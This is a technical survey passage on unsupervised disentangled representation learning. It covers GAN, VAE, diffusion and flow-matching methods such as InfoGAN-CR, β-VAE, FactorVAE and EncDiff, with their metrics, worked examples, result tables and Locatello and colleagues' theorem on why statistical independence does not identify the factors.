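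Kim and Mnih cautioned that their InfoGAN results may reflect their choice of networks. They used networks similar to those of the variational autoencoders they were comparing it against, and InfoGAN may be more sensitive to network design. A larger network gave similar results, but they did not search designs extensively. They added that needing such a search would itself be a weakness of InfoGAN.

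Lin and colleagues started from Kim and Mnih's implementation of InfoGAN, which they list as scoring 0.59 on the FactorVAE metric on dSprites, and added newer techniques for stabilizing GANs. The score rose to 0.82, averaged over 50 runs, about the same as the best results for the FactorVAE model. The earlier low score was therefore mostly due to training problems. Both scores depend on settings chosen using the true factors, which are not available for unlabelled photographs.

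Lin and colleagues then added a second reward to create InfoGAN-CR. The generator makes two pictures that share the value of one code and differ in the rest, and another network tries to identify the shared code. The generator is rewarded when that network succeeds, which encourages each code to have a distinctive effect. Training begins with pairs whose other codes differ widely and moves on to harder ones. This raised the score to 0.88.

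Like mutual information, the new reward cannot in principle distinguish the two heart generators, because a perfect network could recognize a shared a or b exactly as often as a shared x or y. The improvement must therefore come from what real networks learn easily. Lin and colleagues also report data for which this is a poor guide to the underlying factors. Current methods did not recover the coordinates from a version of dSprites based on polar coordinates.

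The InfoGAN-CR paper also proposed a way to choose among trained models without labels. The method treats each model's codes as the true factors, scores every other model against them, and picks the model that agrees best with the rest. It selected a model that scored 0.92 from a set of 76 InfoGAN-CR models. The method relies on good models resembling each other more than bad ones do, which held in this experiment but may not hold if most runs share the same mistake.

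Other GAN results vary more. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) combines InfoGAN's reward with StyleGAN, a design known for realistic pictures. A version about the size of the earlier models scored 0.77 on dSprites, but with a standard deviation of 0.14.

### Directions in trained GANs

A GAN trained without a code may still have useful structure in its noise input z. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), by Voynov and Babenko, notes that in GANs trained on faces, moving z in certain directions adds a smile or glasses. Earlier researchers mostly needed human labels to find such directions.

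Voynov and Babenko's method leaves the generator unchanged and learns a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) describes the procedure and applies it to medical scans. The program moves z along one of the directions, and the reconstructor predicts which one. Training them together favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart and similar on every picture. The directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than z has dimensions. As with InfoGAN-CR, though, an easily recognized effect can still combine two factors, for example by always making a face older and adding glasses.

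Latent directions can be used to edit pictures, but they do not provide a code for a new picture. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) extracts a code from an ordinary StyleGAN 2 after training and finds it competitive with methods that train for disentanglement from the start. *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) introduces a similar method, DisCo, which contrasts the effects of different directions and also works on trained variational autoencoders. These results suggest that some of the separation between factors arises from ordinary training. Other methods instead penalize the generator's Jacobian or Hessian, which describe how the picture changes with the input.

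### Diffusion models

Since 2024, the highest scores have come from diffusion models and their relatives. To train a diffusion model, researchers add a random amount of noise to each picture, and a network learns to predict that noise. The trained network generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. In the disentangling versions, an encoder also turns the clean picture into a code, which the denoising network receives as an extra input. The code helps to the extent that it contains information the noise has hidden.

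*Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple version called EncDiff. Its encoder produces 20 numbers, and a separate small network expands each number into a vector called a token. Cross-attention lets each location in the picture draw more heavily on some tokens than on others. Training minimizes only the error in predicting the noise, with no penalty for dependence between the numbers.

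On 3D Shapes, EncDiff reached a FactorVAE score of 0.999. Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time. Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary decoder lowered the score to 0.537, and replacing cross-attention with a mechanism that applies the whole code everywhere lowered it to 0.911. The disentanglement part of another measure, DCI, which is high if each dimension helps to predict only one factor, fell from 0.969 to 0.178 without diffusion and to 0.637 without cross-attention.

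Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The changing noise level limits how much information passes through at each step, and attention links each token to an area of the picture. Their attention maps show separate tokens for the wall and the floor, which fits the second explanation. That explanation is less convincing for the object's colour and shape, because they affect the same pixels.

Jun, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, accept that unsupervised disentangling is impossible without an explicit inductive bias and propose one called dynamic Gaussian anchoring (DyGA). DyGA groups the values of each token into clusters and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster. They also randomly remove some of the denoising network's internal shortcuts, so that the network relies more on the code. Clusters suit test sets like 3D Shapes,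 where each factor takes between 4 and 15 values.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces noise removal with flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise along a straight line to the data. The method divides this velocity among 20 tokens and penalizes overlap between their shares. Removing the penalty lowered the FactorVAE score from 0.931 to 0.804 on MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered scenes with seven factors.

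The table gives the FactorVAE score followed by the DCI score. Cars3D is a dataset of rendered cars. The InfoGAN-CR figures come from Yang and colleagues, and the rest come from Chi and colleagues.

| Method | Type | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | autoencoder | 0.906 / 0.161 | 0.840 / 0.611 | 0.152 / 0.240 |
| InfoGAN-CR | GAN | 0.411 / 0.020 | 0.587 / 0.478 | 0.439 / 0.241 |
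| DisCo | directions in a trained GAN | 0.855 / 0.271 | 0.877 / 0.708 | 0.371 / 0.292 |
| EncDiff | diffusion | 0.773 / 0.279 | 0.999 / 0.969 | 0.872 / 0.685 |
| DyGA | diffusion | 0.941 / 0.414 | 1.000 / 0.938 | 0.930 / 0.627 |
| Chi and colleagues | flow matching | 0.980 / 0.487 | 1.000 / 0.977 | 0.931 / 0.710 |

InfoGAN-CR scores higher than FactorVAE on MPI3D-toy, though only barely on DCI, and much lower on Cars3D and 3D Shapes. The newer methods have near-perfect scores on 3D Shapes and have improved greatly on MPI3D-toy. Cars3D results are harder to interpret because the dataset's labels leave out factors such as colour and shape, so separating those factors doesn't improve a code's score.

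In DyGA and the flow-matching method, two of the newest methods, each token is a vector. Chi and colleagues follow common practice and use principal component analysis to shorten such codes before scoring them. A high score therefore shows that the shortened code separates the factors, but the original code may spread one factor over many numbers. EncDiff is closer to the strict definition of one number per factor because each of its tokens starts as a single number.

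The number of tokens also matters. Chi and colleagues' method had a FactorVAE score of only 0.443 when it used 5 tokens for the seven factors of MPI3D-toy. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 raised the DCI score from 0.649 to 0.757, but completeness, which measures how far each factor is confined to a single token, fell from 0.609 to 0.573. In the terms of the first section, the code became more modular but less compact.

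Chi and colleagues provide some evidence from CelebA, a dataset of real face photographs. The score they used rises when one dimension predicts a labelled attribute much better than any other dimension does. FactorVAE scored 0.137, EncDiff 0.638, DyGA 0.905 and the flow-matching method 0.913. People chose which attributes to label, so these scores are better evidence of readable codes than scores on rendered cars are. But they cover only labelled attributes of faces, and Yang and colleagues say that complex data remains a challenge for EncDiff, as it does for earlier methods.

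No theorem yet explains why these methods find the right factors without labels. In *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025) study an easier problem with only two variables, content and style, and assume that the style is known. In speech, the content might be the words and the style the speaker's voice. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a suitably trained diffusion model learns a content code that is almost independent of the style.

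Even this does not prevent scrambling, because a model could use one set of codes for the words of one speaker and a rearranged set for another. The speaker could not be identified from the code, but converting a recording to the other voice would change the words. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary speech and images contain some structure that usually prevents this. When it does not, their remedy is to train on extra samples that keep the content and vary the style.

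## β-VAE, FactorVAE and the penalty on total correlation

Unlike a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to turn pictures into codes as well as codes into pictures, so it can give any real picture a code. β-VAE, FactorVAE and related models keep this design and differ mainly in the penalties they add to the training objective.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) starts from a model of how data arise. The model draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, and then draws a data point x from p(x|z), which the decoder computes. The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, whose dimensions are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

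Ideally, training would raise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to real data. Computing this would mean averaging over all possible codes, which is infeasible with a neural network. The encoder gets around the problem by proposing likely codes for each data point. It returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x). Training then maximizes a lower bound on log p(x):

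log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The average is over codes z drawn from q(z|x). The gap between the two sides is the divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of codes for x, so the bound tightens as the encoder improves.

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high if the decoder can redraw the picture from its code. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for one picture lies from the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact formula, summed over the latent dimensions:

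KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension adds nothing to the KL term if the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, but then it contains only noise. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats. The KL term therefore penalizes information, and the encoder uses a dimension only if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

Gradients cannot pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling solve this by drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and computing z = μ + σε, which changes smoothly with μ and σ. In their experiments, one draw per picture was enough with batches of 100.

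### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiply the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Higgins et al. derive the β-VAE objective from the problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. With β = 1, the method is an ordinary VAE. They expected a higher β to favour disentangled codes because it limits how much information the code can carry and pulls the code towards a prior with independent dimensions.

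A single β-VAE trained on pictures of chairs with β = 5 had separate dimensions for rotation, width and leg style. An ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. On CelebA, with β = 250, β-VAE learned dimensions for skin colour and image saturation, and another that ran from elderly men to younger women. This dimension combines age and gender, so it isn't disentangled by the usual definition. β-VAE also failed to isolate sunglasses, though InfoGAN sometimes did.

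The best β depends on the data and the network. Disentanglement first improves as β rises, then gets worse because the code can carry too little information and several factors end up sharing one dimension. Higgins and colleagues choose β with a score that needs some labels, or by looking at latent traversals.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues explain part of the effect by treating each latent dimension as a noisy channel. A high β makes the encoder's distributions for different pictures broad, so they overlap and the decoder sometimes reconstructs one picture as another. This adds least to the reconstruction error when the two pictures look alike, so training places similar pictures next to each other. In a test with a blurred dot that moved in two directions, an ordinary VAE spread the position over four dimensions, with sudden jumps along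 them. With β = 150, the network used two dimensions, and the dot moved smoothly along each.

### Why a larger β costs reconstruction quality

The KL term mixes two quantities. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which is the average of q(z|x) over all data points. Writing q(z|x)/p(z) as q(z|x)/q(z) times q(z)/p(z) and averaging the logarithms gives the split that Kim and Mnih use:

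average KL term = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between data and codes, which measures how much the code retains about the input. KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) measures how far the aggregate code distribution is from the prior. β multiplies both terms. Lowering the KL term pushes the code's dimensions towards independence, because the prior's dimensions are independent, but lowering the mutual information only removes information about the input.

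A case with one factor shows how raising β worsens reconstruction. Suppose each data point is a single number s with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the code is z = √(1 − v) s + √v ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and v is the noise's share of the code's variance. The codes follow the prior exactly for any v, so KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) is zero and there is nothing to disentangle. The mutual information between s and z is ½ ln(1/v), and the best reconstruction of s has a mean squared error of v. If the reconstruction term is the negative squared error divided by 2τ², with τ² fixed at 0.01, the best choice is v = βτ².

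| β | Noise share v | Information (nats) | Typical error in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 doubles the typical error and brings no benefit. At β = 100, the dimension carries no information. A factor with a smaller effect on the picture would be lost at a lower β, which fits Higgins and colleagues' observation that models with a high β lose factors that change few pixels.

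### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih wanted to encourage independence without this extra charge on information. They left the VAE objective as it was and subtracted the total correlation of the codes, multiplied by a weight γ:

VAE objective − γ KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

In the one-factor case, total correlation is zero, so the penalty adds nothing at any γ and the best noise share stays at 0.01.

The penalty is hard to compute because q(z) is a mixture with one Gaussian for each data point (737,280 for dSprites), so evaluating it for a single code takes a pass through the whole dataset. Kim and Mnih tried estimating q(z) from one batch of images. As training went on, the Gaussians became so narrow that they hardly overlapped in ten dimensions, and the estimated density was almost zero at most codes. Even with 10,000 images in the batch, some estimates of total correlation were negative, although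 the true value can't be.

Drawing samples is much easier than computing densities. To sample from q(z), the program picks a random picture, encodes it and draws a code. To sample from the product of the separate distributions, it shuffles each dimension independently across a batch of codes, as in Brakel and Bengio's method. The shuffled codes match the product distribution closely if the batch is large enough.

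A discriminator turns these samples into an estimate of total correlation. Given a code, it returns D, the probability that the code is unshuffled. For the best possible discriminator, as in a GAN, D/(1 − D) is the ratio of q(z) to the product density. The average logarithm of this ratio over unshuffled codes is the total correlation.

We can check this with the four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each has probability ¼ among the real codes but only ½ × ¼ = ⅛ after shuffling. The best discriminator therefore returns ⅔ for each point, so the ratio is ⅔ ÷ ⅓ = 2. Its logarithm is 0.69 nats, the same value we calculated earlier from the entropies.

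One training step on dSprites runs as follows:

1. The program picks 64 pictures at random. The encoder returns ten means and ten standard deviations for each, and the program draws one code per picture.
2. The decoder redraws the pictures, and the discriminator returns D for each code. The program computes the reconstruction term, the KL term and the average of log(D/(1 − D)).
3. Gradient ascent on the FactorVAE objective updates the encoder and decoder, with the discriminator fixed. This improves reconstruction and moves the codes to where the discriminator finds them harder to tell from shuffled ones.
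4. The program picks another 64 pictures, encodes them, draws codes and shuffles each dimension across the batch.
5. The discriminator learns to separate the unshuffled codes of the first batch from the shuffled codes of the second.

Kim and Mnih repeated this 300,000 times for dSprites. The encoder and the discriminator work against each other, as in a GAN, but training was stable. Kim and Mnih attribute the stability to comparing short codes instead of whole pictures. The distributions of real and shuffled codes overlap, while those of real and generated pictures may hardly do so, and so even a strong six-layer discriminator caused no trouble.

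### Other penalties on the same objective

Chen, Li and colleagues independently arrived at the same penalty in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018). They split the KL term into three parts: the mutual information between the input and the latent code, the total correlation, and the distance of each dimension from its own prior. Their β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, which makes its objective the same as FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1.

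The table shows the weight that each method puts on the three parts.

| Method | Information I(x; z) | Total correlation | Distance of single dimensions from the prior | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | none |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | none |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | none |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | covariances between dimensions, and variances other than 1 |
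| AnnealedVAE | – | – | – | difference between the sum of the three parts and a target C |

FactorVAE estimates total correlation with a discriminator, whereas β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from the batch. β-TCVAE always includes the picture that produced the code and adjusts the weights for the size of the dataset. This avoids the near-zero densities that made Kim and Mnih's batch estimate fail, but the result is biased. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, derive an unbiased estimator. It gives the picture that produced the code a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of pictures in the dataset, and splits the remaining weight equally among the others in the batch.

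Chen, Li and colleagues also removed the penalty on mutual information. This made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most. Kim and Mnih tested a penalty on the whole distance between q(z) and the Gaussian prior, which scored somewhat lower than FactorVAE. Dimensions can be independent without being Gaussian, so pushing the codes towards a Gaussian may restrict them unnecessarily.

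*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced DIP-VAE, which uses a simpler penalty. The penalty pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix, so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It takes little compute but doesn't penalize any dependence that leaves the correlation at zero, as in the four points or in code B.

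The method has two versions. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled codes, which include the noise. The difference matters if the code has more dimensions than the data has factors. An unused dimension has a constant mean, so DIP-VAE-I penalizes it for having no variance and may split a factor in two to fill it. In DIP-VAE-II, the noise alone gives that dimension a variance of 1. The penalty weights need tuning for each dataset. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), which uses DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark, sets the weight on covariances from 0.01 for football statistics to 5 for gene-activity data.

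Burgess and colleagues proposed a method that Locatello and colleagues call AnnealedVAE. It penalizes the absolute difference between the KL term and a target C, and raises C slowly during training. The code can carry little information at first, so it should encode whatever improves reconstruction most, then add other factors as C grows. Because C ends high, the final reconstructions need not suffer as they do with β-VAE.

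Burgess and colleagues tested the idea on dSprites with a network that received the true factors and learned how precisely to transmit each one. Below 5 nats, it transmitted only the two position factors. Scale appeared at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the correct shape by 15.4 nats and the correct rotation by 23.8. Because the network received the factors already separated, the experiment shows the order in which they become worth encoding, but doesn't show that a network can find them in images.

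Their explanation for why each factor should get its own dimension is also incomplete. They argue that factors need different precision and that the encoder can only set precision separately for each dimension. But x- and y-position received equal shares of the capacity throughout, so this argument doesn't favor code A over code B. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that a hand-set schedule for C is hard to control across datasets, and instead uses a diffusion model to increase the capacity.

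### The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics

Higgins and colleagues proposed a disentanglement score for data with known factors. They reasoned that if two pictures share one factor, the code dimension for that factor should have nearly the same value in both.

1. Choose one factor at random, such as scale.
2. Generate pairs of pictures that share the value of this factor and vary randomly in the others.
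3. Encode both pictures of each pair and take the absolute difference in every latent dimension.
4. Average the differences over many pairs.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from these averages. Its accuracy is the score.

On dSprites, β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, InfoGAN 73.5% and an ordinary VAE 61.58%. In the same table, the first ten principal components of the raw pixels scored 84.9%. This should have raised doubts, because it is well above the scores for the VAE and InfoGAN, yet Higgins and colleagues say that such components do not generally line up with the factors.

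Kim and Mnih found a more direct failure of the test, using a β-VAE trained on dSprites. The model encoded x-position, y-position and scale in three dimensions and ignored orientation. It still scored 100% when shape was left out of the test, because the classifier had learned to predict orientation as the shared factor whenever none of the three differences was near zero.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE metric, again fixes one factor and varies the rest. It divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, computes the variance of each dimension among the generated pictures, and records only which dimension has the lowest variance. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to the factor that was fixed most often when that dimension had the lowest variance. The score is the share of trials in which this assignment matches the fixed factor.

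The table shows both metrics for an idealized version of the failed model. Each of this model's three dimensions follows one factor exactly, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two random values differ by ⅓ on average.

| Fixed factor | Average differences | Relative variances | Dimension with the lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-position | (0, ⅓, ⅓) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| y-position | (⅓, 0, ⅓) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
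| scale | (⅓, ⅓, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| orientation | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (1, 1, 1) | any, by chance |

A linear classifier can separate the four sets of differences, so the β-VAE metric gives 100%. Under the FactorVAE metric, the vote assigns the three dimensions to x-position, y-position and scale, so it misclassifies every trial with a fixed orientation and the score is 75%.

The new metric is also more practical. Its vote has no training settings to adjust, whereas the older score kept rising the longer the linear classifier trained. The new metric takes a few seconds to compute instead of about half an hour. Across Kim and Mnih's models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.40, so the choice of metric can change which model looks best.

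But a perfect FactorVAE score doesn't guarantee that each dimension follows one factor. If x- and y-positions have equal variance and the axes of the code are rotated by 30 degrees, the first dimension is 0.87x + 0.5y and the second is 0.87y − 0.5x. Fixing x leaves the first dimension with a quarter of its variance and the second with three quarters. Fixing y does the reverse. The dimension with the lower variance always shows which position was fixed, so this code would score 100% even though both dimensions respond to both positions. The score falls to chance only as the rotation approaches 45 degrees, as in code B. Chen, Li and colleagues list the metric as one that detects whether dimensions align with factors, but it detects only large misalignments.

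Both metrics require generating images with one factor held fixed. Kim and Mnih point out that this may be impossible if the data do not contain all combinations of factor values, and that their metric does not suit factors that depend on each other.

### Results over ten random seeds

Kim and Mnih trained FactorVAE and β-VAE with the same encoder and decoder, using ten random seeds for each setting.

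| Measure | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, best average FactorVAE score | about 0.73 (β = 4) | about 0.82 (γ = 40) |
| dSprites, reconstruction error at that setting | about 45 | about 45 |
| dSprites, best single model | 0.814 (β = 4) | 0.889 (γ = 35) |
| 3D Shapes, reconstruction error at the best average score | 3570 (β = 24) | 3515 (γ = 36) |
| 3D Shapes, best single model | 1.00 (β = 32) | 1.00 (γ = 7) |

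On dSprites, FactorVAE separated the factors better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. The best models of both kinds recovered x-position, y-position and scale but captured orientation and shape less well, especially β-VAE. Kim and Mnih attributed the difficulty with shape partly to the Gaussian dimensions, which vary continuously, while shape has only three values (square, ellipse and heart).

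On 3D Shapes, β-VAE and FactorVAE had similar top average scores, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was 1.5% lower. Only the best runs reached perfect scores. In traversals from many seeds, both methods often mixed shape with scale.

The penalty can lower the log-probability a model assigns to the data. On dSprites, this was −51.9 for the best-scoring FactorVAE model, −46.1 for the best β-VAE and −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. On 3D Shapes, however, FactorVAE did better than β-VAE, at −3520 against −3534. For chairs and for rendered and photographed faces, Kim and Mnih could judge the models only by traversals, which looked sensible.

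FactorVAE's discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a higher γ, so the discriminator's gradients helped reduce total correlation even though its estimates were too low. A low estimate on its own is therefore weak evidence that the codes are independent.

Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for separating independent factors. If all but one dimension contained only noise, the dimensions would be independent and the total correlation would be zero, but the remaining dimension could still mix several factors. Calling low total correlation necessary also assumes that the factors themselves are independent.

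### Discrete codes

Gaussian dimensions suit positions better than shapes. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) introduces FactorQVAE, which instead restricts every dimension to values from a single learned list of numbers. During training, the model samples each dimension's value from this list, with numbers closer to the encoder's output more likely to be chosen. FactorQVAE also adds FactorVAE's penalty, using the same shuffling and discriminator, while the version without the penalty is called QVAE.

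The table gives the disentanglement part of DCI. Baykal and colleagues regard the three datasets as easy, medium and hard.

| Method | 3D Shapes | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| FactorVAE | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| QVAE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| FactorQVAE | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The discrete codes also gave better reconstructions. FactorQVAE's squared error on 3D Shapes was less than half of FactorVAE's. But its codes were less compact, with a completeness score on 3D Shapes of 0.65, against 0.79 for FactorVAE. This was partly because Baykal and colleagues gave every model twice as many dimensions as there were factors.

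The penalty on total correlation improved QVAE on all three datasets, but it does not always help. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on MPI3D, and the penalty lowered another discrete model's score on that dataset from 0.33 to 0.29. Some dependence on context remained in FactorQVAE too. In one set of traversals on 3D Shapes, neither of the two dimensions for floor colour could produce an orange floor. No model captured all the factors on MPI3D.

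### Independence between groups of dimensions

Some properties take more than one number to describe, and some factors depend on each other. Li and colleagues' PDisVAE therefore divides the latent dimensions into groups and penalizes dependence only between groups. It replaces total correlation with the divergence between q(z) and the product of the groups' distributions. This penalty disappears when there is only one group, which gives an ordinary VAE, and equals total correlation when each group has one dimension.

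A test of PDisVAE used 805 pictures of a square whose position never fell in two triangular areas, at the top and bottom of the range. This made the square's x and y coordinates dependent on each other, while its size varied independently of both. β-TCVAE, which pushes all four of its dimensions towards independence, mixed size with position. PDisVAE, with two groups of two dimensions, put position in one group and size in the other.

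Li and colleagues compared the learned groups with the true ones only after aligning them, so the method is not meant to recover the original axes within a group. On CelebA, a single dimension for background colour could follow only one path through the possible colours, while a group of two or three dimensions covered a wider range. The user has to choose the number and size of the groups, and Li and colleagues offer no rule for choosing them when the factors are unknown. They also warn that an independent group need not have a single meaning. For example, if women in the photographs more often had warm-coloured backgrounds, gender and background colour would belong in one group.

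In *Disentangling Granularity*, Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) study the effect of group size with a similar method, β-STCVAE. They trained more than 100,000 models on five datasets. As the networks grew, the group size that gave the best lower bound on log p(x) first fell and then rose. They conclude that penalizing all dependence between single dimensions favours simple features, and that larger groups can capture more complex ones. They judged complexity by looking at generated pictures, so this conclusion is less secure than the pattern in the lower bound. β-STCVAE also scored higher than the other methods on several disentanglement metrics, but its scores varied more, and in some comparisons it had 16 dimensions, grouped in pairs, while the other methods had 8.

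LBM-VAE learns the groups from the data. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache et al., 2026) replaces the Gaussian prior with one that clusters the data points and sorts the latent dimensions into blocks at the same time. On 3D Shapes, LBM-VAE's DCI disentanglement score averaged 0.899 over ten seeds, compared with 0.603 for β-VAE and 0.741 for β-TCVAE. One block held only orientation and another only wall hue, but a third still mixed object hue, shape and floor hue.

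LBM-VAE did less well on a score that requires each factor to stay in one dimension. It averaged 0.452, above the 0.312 of β-TCVAE but below the 0.616 of a β-VAE with a further penalty. This is expected because LBM-VAE deliberately spreads factors over blocks. Essalih and colleagues also used knowledge of the test data to choose the settings, allowing at most six blocks and four clusters because 3D Shapes has six factors and four object shapes. Nobody would know these numbers in advance for ordinary photographs.

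## Why statistical independence does not determine the factors

FactorVAE or predictability minimization can succeed completely and still produce a code that mixes the true factors. This can happen even when the latent dimensions are independent, the code loses no information, the true factors are independent, and there is plenty of data.

### Counting the codes for independent bits

If the factors are two independent fair bits, b₁ and b₂, for example whether a shape is a square or a heart and whether it is large or small, then all four combinations are equally likely. A one-to-one code gives each combination its own pair of binary digits. There are 4! = 24 such codes, and all of them are factorial, as with Schmidhuber's four equally likely patterns.

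Only 8 of the 24 codes keep each bit in its own dimension (two possible orders, times four ways of swapping 0s and 1s). In the other 16, one dimension holds one of the bits and the other dimension records whether the two bits agree. One of these is (b₁, b₁ XOR b₂):

| b₁ | b₂ | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

The code has a total correlation of zero, even though b₂ is the XOR of the two digits. Changing b₂ changes only the second digit, but changing b₁ changes both.

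The proportion of codes that keep the bits separate shrinks quickly as bits are added. Four bits have 16! (about 2.1 × 10¹³) one-to-one codes, all factorial, but only 4! × 2⁴ = 384 of them, about one in 54 billion, keep the bits separate. dSprites has the same weakness because each of its 737,280 combinations of factor values occurs once. Reassigning those combinations among the pictures in any order would still give a factorial code.

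The fairness of the bits matters here. The section on predictability minimization had an example with two properties that are each present a third of the time, so the four patterns have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. A two-digit code for them is factorial only if the probabilities of (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same product as those of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Only 8 codes meet this condition, and they are the 8 that give each property its own digit. So for these unfair bits, independence does determine the factors. Uneven probabilities do not identify continuous factors in this way, because stretching and squeezing can turn any continuous distribution into any other, including a uniform one.

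### Rotating Gaussian factors

As the first section noted, the sum and difference of two independent Gaussian positions with equal variance are also independent. If x and y have mean 0 and variance 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives rescaled versions of the two:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2.

These also have mean 0 and variance 1, so u and v have exactly the same joint distribution as x and y.

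One decoder takes x and y and draws the heart there. Another takes u and v, rotates them back to x and y, and draws the same heart. If both receive independent Gaussian noise, they produce the same distribution of pictures. Their codes also have the same total correlation, distance from the Gaussian prior and mutual information with the picture, and only their traversals differ. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this classical problem returns in many VAEs and GANs because they assume Gaussian latent variables.

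### Locatello and colleagues' Theorem 1

With non-Gaussian factors, a plain rotation makes the dimensions dependent, which is why linear ICA can undo it. But a nonlinear code can change the shape of the distribution before and after the rotation, which is how Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, construct a mixed code for any independent continuous factors:

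1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, the share of cases with a value no larger. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has the same percentile in a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables.
4. Turn the rotated values back into percentiles, and the percentiles back into values with the original distributions.

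The table shows these steps for three hearts, using a rotation of 45 degrees. The positions are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so each position already equals its percentile.

| Position (x, y) | Gaussian values | After rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |

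Moving a heart along either axis changes both new numbers. Yet over all hearts, the new numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, just like x and y. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls such a map a "rotated-Gaussian" automorphism, meaning a map from a space to itself that leaves the distribution unchanged.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors, with d > 1 and density p(z) = p(z₁)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the range of z onto itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every partial derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is non-zero almost everywhere.

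| Part of the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d > 1 | A single factor has nothing to mix with. |
| z has a density | The factors are continuous. The unfair bits show that the result can fail for discrete ones. |
| The density is a product | The factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. |
| f is one-to-one and onto the same range | The mixed code keeps all the information, and its values stay within the original limits. |
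| Every derivative is non-zero almost everywhere | Each new dimension responds to every factor, except perhaps at points with a total probability of zero. |
| f(z) is distributed like z | No statistic of the codes alone can tell the two apart. |

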